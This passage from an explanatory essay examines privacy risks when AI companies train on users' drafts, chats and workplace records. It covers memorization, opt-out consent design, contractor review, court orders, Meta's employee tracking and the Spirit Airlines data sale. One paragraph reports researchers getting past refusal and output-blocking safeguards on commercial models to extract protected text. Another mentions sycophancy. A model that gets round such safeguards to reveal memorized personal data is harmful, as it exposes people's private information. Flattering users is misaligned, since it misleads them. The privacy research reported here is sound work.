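exact copies. In the email experiment, this would fall between the eight copies that left a clear trace and the 16 that often allowed extraction. The same copies would probably have less effect in a very large training set, as the Smart Compose results suggest.

A safe limit on the number of copies is hard to set. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no trace of codes planted twice when every code in the training data appeared twice. When they added other codes with up to 64 copies, exposure for the codes planted twice rose well above chance. Moving eight copies from the first fifth of training to the last also raised median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, or from about 1,040th place to 90th, though the effect reversed in some tests where the training steps became smaller over time. A company would therefore have to test its own training procedure with its own mixture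 of data.

### Finding out whether a company used your text

Ruth might want to know whether a company trained on her drafts, even if nobody can extract them. Someone who already has the text can use a *membership test* to look for evidence. One approach compares the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability assigned by a similar model that wasn't trained on it. For preference training, a tester can check whether the model favours the chosen version over the rejected one by an unusual margin.

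Reinforcement learning leaves fewer clues about what a model was trained on. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 known problems into 640 training prompts and found a far stronger trace of them after imitation than after reinforcement learning. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) could still detect which prompts a model had trained on by comparing its success rate and answers before and after training. But that comparison requires the earlier version of the model, which the company has and Ruth doesn't. So the training method that best protects her words also makes it harder for her to prove that the company used them.

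A user like Ruth could plant a secret of her own by typing a random nine-digit number into her drafts for a few months, then later measuring its exposure. A number the model had never seen would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 20 bits, so a result that high would be strong evidence that a company had broken a promise not to train on her text.

A low result would prove nothing, since even a phrase repeated 10,000 times had an exposure of only 10 in Smart Compose. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which companies may not provide. Ahmed and colleagues had only the answer text from the four commercial models they tested. An outside auditor with fuller access could run the test for many users at once.

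The fact that a person's text is in a dataset can itself be private. Somebody who learned that Ruth's email was in a dataset of messages from patients would learn something about her health. The danger is smaller in a dataset of all users' drafts, where her inclusion reveals little more than that she used the product.

### What the safeguards miss

Removing duplicates is the simplest way to reduce memorization. Merlin cites a finding that removing exact repetitions cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. But in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), models trained on data without duplicates memorized only slightly less, perhaps because they went through parts of that data twice. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a cautious clean-up left near-duplicates behind and hardly affected the examples the model had memorized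 most strongly. Some of these may have been unusual texts with no duplicates to remove. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) confirms that models also memorize text that appears only once or a few times.

It also matters which draft the software keeps. If it reduces Ruth's 40 versions to one, that version might contain the diagnosis, unless the software always keeps the last.

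A company can search for personal data before training. OpenAI released a tool for this, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, it detects personal data including names, addresses, account numbers and private dates. OpenAI acknowledges that the tool can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. Ruth's deleted threat to resign contains no identifier. Carlini and colleagues recommend filtering wherever possible, but conclude that no list of forbidden patterns can be complete, because people write secrets in unexpected formats and make typos.

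A filter that works inconsistently could make memorization worse. Suppose it removes a patient number from a rough draft but misses it in the finished email, where the writer has added spaces between the digits. The model can no longer copy the number from the draft, so training pushes it to memorize the number. Schwarzschild and colleagues found high exposure in this condition. A company should check that its filter treats both versions of a text the same way, and drop the whole record if it doesn't.

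Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and separate software can block answers that match protected text. Ahmed and colleagues got past such protections on two commercial models by altering their instruction, and two other models complied with the unaltered one. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, the number of addresses the largest model revealed more than doubled, while its refusal rate did not change.

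Blocking exact matches also misses secrets that a model repeats in different words. Barbero and colleagues found that comparing strings of characters missed at least nine-tenths of the training data they could recover by comparing meanings. Their method suits mathematics problems, which can be almost identical except for a few numbers. It would be less reliable for emails. Thousands of people ask for fewer late shifts in similar terms, so a match in meaning might be a coincidence.

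To block Ruth's sentences, the company would also have to keep a list of them, or something derived from them. OpenAI lets people request the removal of personal data from its models' outputs, according to its *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*. That helps someone who has seen a leak, but Ruth is unlikely to find out if a model's output reveals her illness to a stranger.

Of these protections, only training with differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising the secret. When Carlini and colleagues used it, exposure fell almost to the level of chance, though their model also became less accurate.

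### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

None of these safeguards helps if somebody reads the stored text. In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The report, for the technology site 404 Media, draws on leaked instructions, the contractors' rating system and prompts that Cox saw.

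A contractor chooses a task, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and criticises several possible answers. Contractors do not see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of the user's "memories", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they live. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself. Someone who works with the prompts didn't think users knew that people were reading them.

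OpenAI told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter before contractors see them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Contractors are instructed to report any personal information they find, but by then they have read it. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, a commentary on a German website, fairly points out that there was no security breach, since nobody had hacked anything and no access control had failed. Human rating is a standard part of training, and the new elements were the programme's scale and its use of real conversations. The lack of a breach doesn't make the practice less intrusive for Ruth, because a stranger has read her email whether or not the company intended it.

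The contractors' instructions also include teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Users' ratings can make sycophancy worse, because a user has more reason than a paid reader to reward flattery. But paid readers can judge an answer only if they see what the user wrote, so a company that relies less on users' reactions may need more strangers to read users' conversations. Using volunteers' prompts would avoid much of this conflict.

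### Accidents and intruders

Some conversations have become public without a contractor's involvement. In August 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results. OpenAI replied that the users had ticked a box to make them public, but later worked to remove the pages when it became clear that people had misunderstood the option. ChatGPT prompts then appeared in an analytics tool that Google provides to website owners. According to Ars Technica's *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, none of these users had chosen to share anything, and it remained unclear how many were affected.

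Neither leak required a model to memorize anything, and neither did Grok Build's upload of passwords and documents from a user's computer. An intruder who copied a store of such data would get complete files, perhaps with account details attached, whereas someone attacking the model has to find the right prompt, such as a document's opening words, and then work out whether the output is real.

### Court access to stored chats

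A court can require a company to keep conversations it promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and in 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output data. OpenAI called the newspaper's request "vastly overbroad", argued that keeping users' data indefinitely conflicted with its policies, and appealed.

Willison noted at the time that the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and many developers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Developers with a zero-retention agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers. So individuals had less protection than large organisations, as they do under the companies' rules on training.

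The newspaper then asked for the conversations themselves. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, it hoped to find users who had asked ChatGPT to reproduce articles to avoid its paywall. Its lawyers pointed out that another AI company had already handed over five million chats in a different case. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, while a spokesperson for the newspaper said that no user's privacy was at risk. *Your ChatGPT History Is Not Private* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce about 20 million conversations without names or other direct identifiers, and that OpenAI failed to get the order reversed.

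A conversation can identify someone even after names are removed. If Ruth pasted in her manager's message, a colleague might recognise her from the workplace, the shift pattern and the illness. Removing names still protects many users, and handing conversations to lawyers for a lawsuit is much less harmful than publishing them.

The *Times* wanted to learn about OpenAI's product, not about any particular user, but a future litigant, such as an employer in a dispute with Ruth over her hours, might want one person's drafts. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company could have to produce a user's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, and called this "very screwed up" (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*).

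### How training lengthens the risk

Contractors, accidents and courts have exposed real users' conversations. The experiments on models mostly recovered planted secrets, public emails and published books, and none found a user's private draft in a commercial assistant's answers. This evidence may understate the risk from models relative to the other routes, because a leaked file or a court order leaves a trail, while a stranger who receives a user's diagnosis from a chatbot may not realise that it belongs to a real person. A company can also delete a file in seconds, but it may have to retrain a model to remove a secret the model has memorized.

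Stored text can leak even if a company never trains on it, but a company that wants to train has a reason to store more text and keep it longer. Anthropic keeps a conversation for five years if the user agrees to training, instead of 30 days. If an intruder broke in during the third year, the conversation of a user who had agreed would still be stored.

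## Whether an opt-out amounts to consent

Anthropic's basis for keeping a user's chats for five years is that the user allowed training. Some of these users chose to allow it, while others left Anthropic's default setting unchanged. The difference matters because one objection to training on drafts is that the company used people's words without asking, which applies even if the model never leaks them. That objection fails if offering an opt-out counts as asking.

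### When silence means yes

Suppose a neighbour texts you, "I'll borrow your ladder on Saturday unless you say no." If you read the message and don't answer, the neighbour can fairly take the ladder. Your silence would mean nothing, though, if you never saw the message. Not opting out can therefore express agreement, but only from people who noticed the choice, understood it and could easily have refused.

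European law is stricter about consent, which is one of six grounds on which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations process personal data. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) explain in *(Un)informed Consent* that valid consent requires "a clear affirmative act" and must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, and people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

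For Ruth, consent to training would involve five things:

1. *Information.* She knows that the company wants to train on her emails, including text she deletes.
2. *A real choice.* She can refuse and keep using the assistant.
3. *A specific purpose.* She agrees to training, and not just to something vague like "improving our services".
4. *An affirmative act.* She does something that means yes.
5. *Withdrawal.* She can change her mind later.

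An opt-out that relies on silence lacks the fourth element, so it isn't consent under the GDPR. For users in Europe, GitHub relies on legitimate interest rather than consent, a legal ground that doesn't require agreement. The five elements are still useful for comparing designs, because some opt-outs come much closer to consent than others.

### GitHub's 30 days' notice

GitHub announced its policy on 25 March 2026, 30 days before it took effect. Anyone who read the announcement learned what data GitHub wanted, how to refuse, and that they would not lose any features if they did. GitHub also kept people opted out if they had already switched off an older setting that let it collect the same data for product improvements.

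GitHub was less careful with people who had left the older setting on. At most, they had accepted product improvements, but GitHub now treats the same inaction as permission to train AI models. GitHub also expects that it may add more products to the policy, which could widen the purpose further.

Thirty days is enough time to opt out for someone who hears the news. But a programmer on parental leave from March to May might not have heard it, and the first prompt she typed on her return could have become training data.

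Users have to opt out in their settings. GitHub directs them to "Privacy", while *Only with opt-out*, a report from the German technology news site heise, directs them to "Copilot/Features". Each account has a single yes-or-no setting, so a freelancer willing to share a hobby project but not a client's code has to share both or neither. Heise reports that users complained about having only one setting.

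### Anthropic's pop-up

*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that before its 2025 update, Anthropic trained on chats only if a user had explicitly switched this on. Anthropic then emailed users about the change and showed them a pop-up. Existing users first had until 28 September to decide, according to heise's *Opt-out required*, and later until 8 October. After that, they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude.

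Nobody could keep using Claude for long without seeing the screen, so Anthropic didn't depend on people reading its blog. That made its approach better than GitHub's in one important respect.

The screen itself was worse, with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on. Clicking "Accept" without changing the switch accepted the new terms, which everybody had to do, and also allowed training, which was optional. Anthropic can't tell from the click whether a user meant to do both. Two buttons of the same size, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have settled this with one more click.

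The update also reversed Anthropic's default. Users who clicked past the notice were now included in training, whereas ignoring the subject had previously kept them out.

Anthropic's new terms apply only to new or resumed chats, which protects most old conversations. But suppose Ruth discussed her illness with Claude in June 2025, when Anthropic would not train on the chat unless she opted in. If she left the training switch on and added one more question in November, she resumed the chat, and Anthropic makes no exception in its announcement for the older messages.

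### Six companies' policies

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University examined what chatbot companies tell their users. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They read each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to see what else new users are shown.

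This gave them 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The researchers labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and checked one another's work.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its chatbot. According to the notice, the company may use conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

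They found no clear way to opt out in Amazon's or Meta's documents. Their account of Google is inconsistent, since their summary table lists a way to opt out but their text describes no clear one. Google does let users opt out through the Keep Activity setting, but the same setting controls whether Gemini saves their chats. Users who refuse training therefore also give up their chat history, which makes the choice less free than GitHub's.

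Important facts were often missing from the main privacy policy. The researchers had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices. Only Microsoft stated that it removes details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

The companies also differ in how they treat teenagers. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic doesn't let anyone under 18 have an account. Google trains on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in, so it already runs an opt-in within the same product. The other three accept teenagers and describe no separate rule for them, so King and colleagues think they probably train on teenagers' chats by default.

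OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. That reading is a little harsh, since the promised benefit may be real. But the label includes only the reason to agree and omits that contractors may read the chats.

King and colleagues make five proposals:

- a comprehensive federal privacy law in the United States
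- a requirement that companies get users to opt in before training on their chats
- clear, standardised explanations of how companies use data for AI
- automatic removal of personal information from what users type
- more work on chatbots that protect privacy by design

The opt-in requirement follows from their view of consent, but they don't estimate how much worse the requirement would make the models. Their study covers what companies write, so it can't show what users understand.

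### How many users know

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 35.8% knew that companies could train on what they typed, and only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. Most of the others had not chosen to stay opted in, because they didn't know they had a choice. Awareness may have risen since, especially among Claude users who saw the pop-up.

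People who know about an opt-out may not understand it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), researchers showed people various privacy controls for chatbots that offer emotional support. Among those shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations before, and the most common concern was confusion about how training works. They were also much less willing to use a chatbot with this control than one that let them delete their data. A company that explains its opt-out clearly may therefore put some customers off, which gives it a reason to keep the explanation short.

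Other users worry that the product will work less well if they opt out. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) collected complaints about bugs that appeared after people opted out of training. Some wondered whether opting out had blocked ChatGPT's voice feature. Even if the opt-out caused none of this, people who fear losing features don't feel free to refuse. One user also complained that OpenAI had renamed the training setting, which made guides to finding it outdated.

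### How much the default decides

The best experiments on consent screens concern cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Utz and colleagues tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as marketing, with every box already ticked, while others saw the same list with only necessary cookies ticked. The researchers also obtained records on 2,000 websites from Cookiebot, which supplies such notices. The table gives the share of visitors who accepted, excluding those who neither accepted nor declined.

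| Data | Optional boxes empty | All boxes ticked in advance |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

On the shopping website, 0.16% was two people out of 1,239. Most people submitted whatever the notice already contained, typically within seven or eight seconds, so it would be wrong to conclude that almost everyone opposed cookies, or that over 80% supported them. The researchers surveyed 61 people who had clicked a notice, and 44 said they did so because it annoyed them.

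More visitors agreed when asked a plain question than when shown empty boxes. When a notice had equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more visitors accepted than when it had only an unhighlighted "Accept" button. Even with the single button, 39.2% of mobile visitors and 21.1% of desktop visitors clicked it. So a company that makes both answers equally easy can still expect many people to agree. The percentages may not apply to drafts, because most visitors spent less than ten seconds on this website, while people use an editor every day and trust it with much more.

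Defaults are just as powerful when they favour refusal. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals telling AI companies not to train on them. The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a website-building platform's sites when the platform switched it on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Keeping a default therefore doesn't show that a user supports AI training or that a website owner opposes it.

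Companies rarely publish opt-out rates for AI training. In May 2025, Cursor said that half its users had Privacy Mode on (Willison, 2025). This doesn't mean that half refused training, because the mode is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Individuals choose when they create an account, but they can make the wrong choice by mistake. In a guide for the privacy company DeleteMe, one writer admits to allowing training by accident.

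### What a later refusal can't undo

Like GitHub's opt-out, the settings in Claude and ChatGPT apply only to future training. They don't remove anything from models that have finished training, as Tom's Guide explains. If Ruth leaves the setting on in January, the company trains a model in March, and she opts out in June, the March model stays as it is. European law accepts this to some extent, because withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

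A company could give people time to reconsider by waiting 30 days before training on new data and discarding the data of anyone who opts out during that time. But a company that trains quickly on new data can't wait that long. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a programmer who opts out in the evening may be too late to exclude the edits they made that morning.

Some data remains available even after an opt-out, such as conversations that Anthropic flags for safety review. Cursor makes a similar exception, according to ConductAtlas. These exceptions are reasonable for catching scammers, but software also flags innocent people, who may never find out.

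Ratings are harder to justify as an exception. Someone who clicks thumbs-down wants to complain about an answer, and may not realise that this can make the whole conversation available for training. Anthropic also keeps this feedback for five years. A short warning beside the button would fix most of the problem.

An opt-out may also cover less than people expect. ConductAtlas reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, offers one only to logged-in users. JetBrains doesn't link the setting to a user's account, so people with free non-commercial licences have to opt out again on every new computer. JetBrains does this for privacy and notifies people when they add a machine, but someone who opted out once could reasonably expect that choice to last.

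### People who never used the product

Even if Ruth's consent is perfect, her draft may include a message from her manager or describe the manager, who hasn't consented. Grosse and Ebert give a more serious example, in which an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a customer's complaint and pastes in the customer's name, email address and account number. The employee can change the training setting, but the customer doesn't know it exists.

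Wheeler reports that Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who don't use its products. The policy helps only people who suspect that Anthropic has their data, and Ruth's manager has no reason to suspect this.

Asking everyone named in a draft for consent would be unreasonable, since nobody needs a colleague's permission to complain about them to a friend. But a company that trains on the draft is using it to build a product, which the friend doesn't do. The company could respect this difference without contacting anyone by excluding text that the user pasted in or received from somebody else, which the editor can usually distinguish from what the user typed. The manager would still appear in Ruth's own sentences, so the company would have to remove names as well.

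### An objection that depends on the country

Whether people can object at all may depend on where they live. In October 2026 Meta published new terms for businesses that use Facebook and Instagram. The terms would have let Meta collect content from websites associated with a business's account and use it for purposes including training. In *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) saw no way for a business to refuse except by deleting its account. The terms covered published websites, not drafts, but the dispute shows that the right to object can be unequal.

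People in the EU and UK could fill in a form objecting to Meta's use of their information for AI. Two of them told other Instagram users how they had done it, and both said Meta approved their objections. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reports that the option didn't appear in the United States. When Cole used software that made her computer seem to be in London, she found the form, but Meta told her it was available only in certain regions. She suspected access depended on where a person had created their account.

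Even in Europe, the form may not have protected a small firm's website. The form covers personal information, and European data protection law generally doesn't apply to information about companies.

Public pressure did more than the form. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train", and put them on hold in early November. A Norwegian court had temporarily suspended them in a case backed by 180 media companies, and the UK's competition regulator had said it would investigate. The pause doesn't end all such use, because Meta's existing advertising terms let it crawl advertisers' websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*).

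### Four designs for the same editor

Suppose Ruth's editor has 1,000 users, and the company wants to train on their drafts. If they all thought about it carefully, 300 would refuse, 200 would agree, and 500 wouldn't mind either way. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare four designs.

| Design | What Ruth knows | What the company gets | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
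| On by default | Perhaps nothing, unless she saw an announcement | Data from 958 users | 258 of them would have refused |
| Forced choice, nothing preset | That the company wants to train on her drafts | Data from about 460 users | People in a hurry click the wrong button, including 30 who would have refused |
| Opt-in through the settings | Perhaps nothing, but the company leaves her drafts alone | Data from about 21 users | Most people who would have agreed never find the setting |
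| Separate choices for prompts, edits and deleted text | Which kinds of data the company wants | Probably many people's prompts and few people's deleted text | More questions to read, and more people who refuse everything |

The first figure assumes that 14.1% of the 300 objectors know they can opt out, as in Grosse and Ebert's survey, and that everyone who knows does so. The second assumes that the 500 people without a strong view split evenly, and that one in ten of the people with a strong view clicks the wrong button. The company then gets data from 250 people without a strong view, 180 who agree and 30 who object. The third uses the highest rate at which website owners in Lawenda's study switched on a setting themselves.

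With a forced choice, the company gets data from about half as many people as it would if sharing were the default, but from far fewer who object. An editor with a million users would still have 460,000 contributors, which is plenty if small, carefully chosen datasets work as well as they have so far. Lawenda similarly concludes that asking website owners during set-up gives the best evidence of an informed choice.

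The opt-in does badly here because the company hides it. If the company invited each user once, more people would join, as 21% of the Australian parents did when researchers asked to link their children's medical records. A prominent opt-in is close to a forced choice, except that the company treats people who ignore the question as having refused.

Separate choices fit people's reasons best. Ruth might not mind the company learning that she removed the assistant's grovelling last line, but object to it keeping the diagnosis she pasted in and then deleted. The editor tracks which words the assistant wrote, so it could record the first deletion and discard the second. But if the assistant had repeated the diagnosis in its own draft, the record of Ruth deleting that sentence would include the diagnosis. To prevent this, the company would have to wait until she sent the email, then remove whatever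 she had deleted about her illness from every record, including the prompts.

But Utz and colleagues found that people were more likely to decline when a notice offered more choices, and three questions are a lot for somebody who wants to write an email. The company could ask one question about prompts and edits, with two equal buttons, and leave users' own deleted text out of training unless they change a separate setting. The line from Ruth's clinic letter would then stay out of training whichever button she clicked.

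## Drafts written at work

If Ruth writes to her manager from a work account, she may never be asked whether AI models can train on her drafts. Her employer chose the assistant, accepted its terms and controls its settings. AI companies mostly don't train on business customers' data by default, but an employer can opt in. The employer can also record its staff's work itself, or sell its old files.

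Several people have an interest in a work draft. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. But Ruth wrote the email, and it concerns her health. If she were answering a client's complaint, the draft would contain the client's details. An employee who dislikes her employer's terms can't refuse them as easily as she could stop using a writing app, because she may lose her job.

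### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their computers. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that internal memos seen by Reuters described a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. It would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in work-related apps and websites. A keystroke log includes drafts because it records every sentence that somebody types and then deletes.

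Meta wanted to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, but its models were poor at ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, confirmed that the data would help train its models. He said Meta would not use it to assess anyone's performance and had safeguards to protect "sensitive content", but did not explain what that covered. In another memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, looked forward to agents that would "primarily do the work" and learn from the moments when employees "felt the need to intervene". These interventions are corrections, similar to those Cursor wants from its customers.

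Because the tool could observe employees in Gmail, they asked how Meta would keep their medical and financial information out of the recordings. Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. When somebody asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports his answers from screenshots of internal discussions. Meta did not use the tool on staff in Europe, where privacy and employment law are stricter. The same week, the company confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

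By early June, more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the tool. Meta then told staff that they could pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and summarised in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). A worker can pause the tool before opening a bank statement, but not before a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about a divorce.

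In a later interview, reported in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that Meta had added an "infinite pause" a couple of weeks after the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the memo, unless he meant that people could keep renewing the half-hour pause. He also said that Meta had been collecting too many similar examples and that models learn more from variety. If so, Meta had little reason to make everyone take part, because a varied group of volunteers could have supplied varied examples.

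The recordings then became visible inside the company. An employee discovered the problem on 18 June, and a first attempt to fix it failed, according to a Meta vice president cited by Outlook Business. Meta confirmed the incident, suspended the programme and said it had no sign that staff had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth said publicly that a researcher had put a transformed version of the data somewhere it should not have been, and that nobody had broken in from outside.

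Details of the data's contents come from internal documents rather than Meta's public statements. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice referred to 45,000 database tables and that the exposed material included full prompts, private conversations and performance data. Stone's promise had covered only how Meta would use the recordings, so it could not prevent a manager from reading them once the access controls had failed.

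The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme and indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed. The company has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings, so it may already have trained one on data from people who had no way to refuse.

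### Google's purchase of an airline's messages

An employer can also sell records it made for other reasons. Spirit Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, shut down in May 2026 and auctioned its internal data during its bankruptcy. *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Google won with a bid of $10 million, ahead of $7.5 million from Mercor, an AI recruiting company. The archive includes roughly 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. Google's bid comes to less than two cents per email or message, even if the rest of the archive is worth nothing.

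The flight attendants' union also counted in the archive 3.4 million payroll records, 1.09 million time cards and 37.5 million items from Microsoft's file storage services, according to CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*. Those services can keep earlier versions of a document, so the archive may well contain drafts that their authors never sent to anyone.

Google said it would receive no personal information because another company would remove it first. The Association of Flight Attendants, a union, objected that the sale agreement protected consumers, though the files were mostly about employees. The union wanted its members' information taken out, but did not ask the court to stop Spirit from selling data.

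The union was particularly worried about a clause requiring the clean-up to preserve "referential integrity", which means keeping the links between records. Suppose the software replaces a flight attendant's name with "Employee 4821" everywhere. A time card places Employee 4821 at a small crew base on 3 March. A chat message from that night mentions a passenger's heart attack, and a week later Employee 4821 complains about a supervisor in an email. Anyone who worked on that flight could guess who wrote the complaint. But the links also help make the archive useful for training agents, because a task at work often runs from an email to a spreadsheet to a reply.

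Members of Congress raised the same problem in a letter published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026). They pointed out that Spirit had collected far more private information about its employees than about its customers, although the law protects customers better. They asked the companies to leave out employee information wherever possible and to agree with the affected workers on a method of de-identification.

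The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted new terms, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November. The table lists the terms as Smalley (2026) reported them in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. The last column is an assessment of what the terms leave open.

| Concern | What Google agreed to | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive records | Exclude health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents | Somebody may have discussed the same facts in an ordinary email or chat |
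| Poor de-identification | A stricter process, and a review by an independent assessor chosen with the union | Unusual events can identify a person without a name |
| Deliberate re-identification | Not to attempt it | The promise does not bind an intruder who steals the data |

These terms are much better than the original, particularly the independent review, because without it employees would have had to take Google's word for the clean-up. The flight attendants won them because they had a union with lawyers. Meta's employees collected 1,800 signatures, but nobody outside the company checked how it stored their recordings.

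### A thousand dollars for a story's drafts

Some buyers want drafts in particular. In *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026), the journalist Jules Roscoe describes an offer from Handshake, a job-search company that also recruits people to train AI models. Handshake wanted the complete record of a news story, including the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, successive drafts, the editor's changes and any later correction. In its message, the company called the progression from draft to published piece to correction "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us".

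Handshake offered $1,000 for each story that came with at least 50 documents. That is at most $20 a document, up to about 1,200 times what Google paid for each of Spirit's messages. The comparison is rough, because Handshake wanted selected sets and Google bought a bulk archive. Still, the difference in price fits GitHub's and Zed's experience that finished work is a poor substitute for a record of revisions.

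Handshake said it wanted to test how well AI handles professional work, which is less intrusive than training a model to write like the reporter. But it made the offer to an individual reporter, who may not have the right to accept it. A publisher may own the drafts, an editor wrote the comments on them, and the people in the interview transcripts were talking to a journalist.

Other data companies are buying work files. Nearly all claim that no personal information reaches the models, according to WIRED, as quoted in EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. EPIC, an American privacy group that supported the flight attendants in court, doubts that anonymizing can fully solve the problem.

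### How far ownership goes

Employers' simplest argument is that they own the text. A company that pays somebody to write a manual can sell the manual, and by the same reasoning it could sell the emails. This is convincing for manuals and most code, but much less so for Ruth's email requesting fewer late shifts. Owning the copyright in that email would let her employer copy her sentences, but would not settle whether the employer may pass on her diagnosis.

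Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off work computers does not help Ruth either. Her illness is private, but she has to discuss it with her manager, and the normal place to do that is company email. Meta's employees had similar worries about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

Employers also argue that the recordings produce better tools. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told staff that models learn best when they "watch very smart people work" (Ynetnews, *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data*). GitHub trained its next-edit model on recordings of employees, which supports this argument. But those employees had volunteered, so the example supports recording people at work but not forcing them to take part.

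In a bankruptcy, selling data can benefit the staff. The union's president, Sara Nelson, told Hong that Spirit still owed flight attendants holiday and sick pay. A bankrupt company normally has to pay as much as it can of the wages it owes, so a higher price for the archive might help to cover them. Nelson still called the sale "adding insult to injury".

### Consent from someone who can be fired

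Valid consent requires a real choice, and an employee asked by a manager may not feel free to refuse. Even an optional programme would put pressure on employees if their managers could see who declined, especially during layoffs. An employer could reduce this pressure by having an outside firm run the sign-up and report only how many people joined. JetBrains' rule that both the programmer and an administrator must agree is also a good start, but it does not hide the programmer's answer from the employer.

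Many workers also object to training their own replacements. Meta did not say it would replace the people it recorded, but Bosworth's plan for agents to do most of the work gave them reason to worry. De-identifying the data does not address this objection, because a model that can do Ruth's job threatens it even if her name was removed from the training data.

An individual opt-out would not help much either. If Ruth refused and her colleagues agreed, the company could train the same model without her data, or it could buy another firm's records. Workers who fear replacement therefore need terms they can negotiate together, such as a share of the savings or a guarantee about jobs.

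### A proposed ban in Washington State

Washington State's proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would effectively bar employers from using workplace emails and chat messages to train AI models, whether their own or another company's, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). It would also prohibit selling de-identified records. The bill's sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers can currently treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs".

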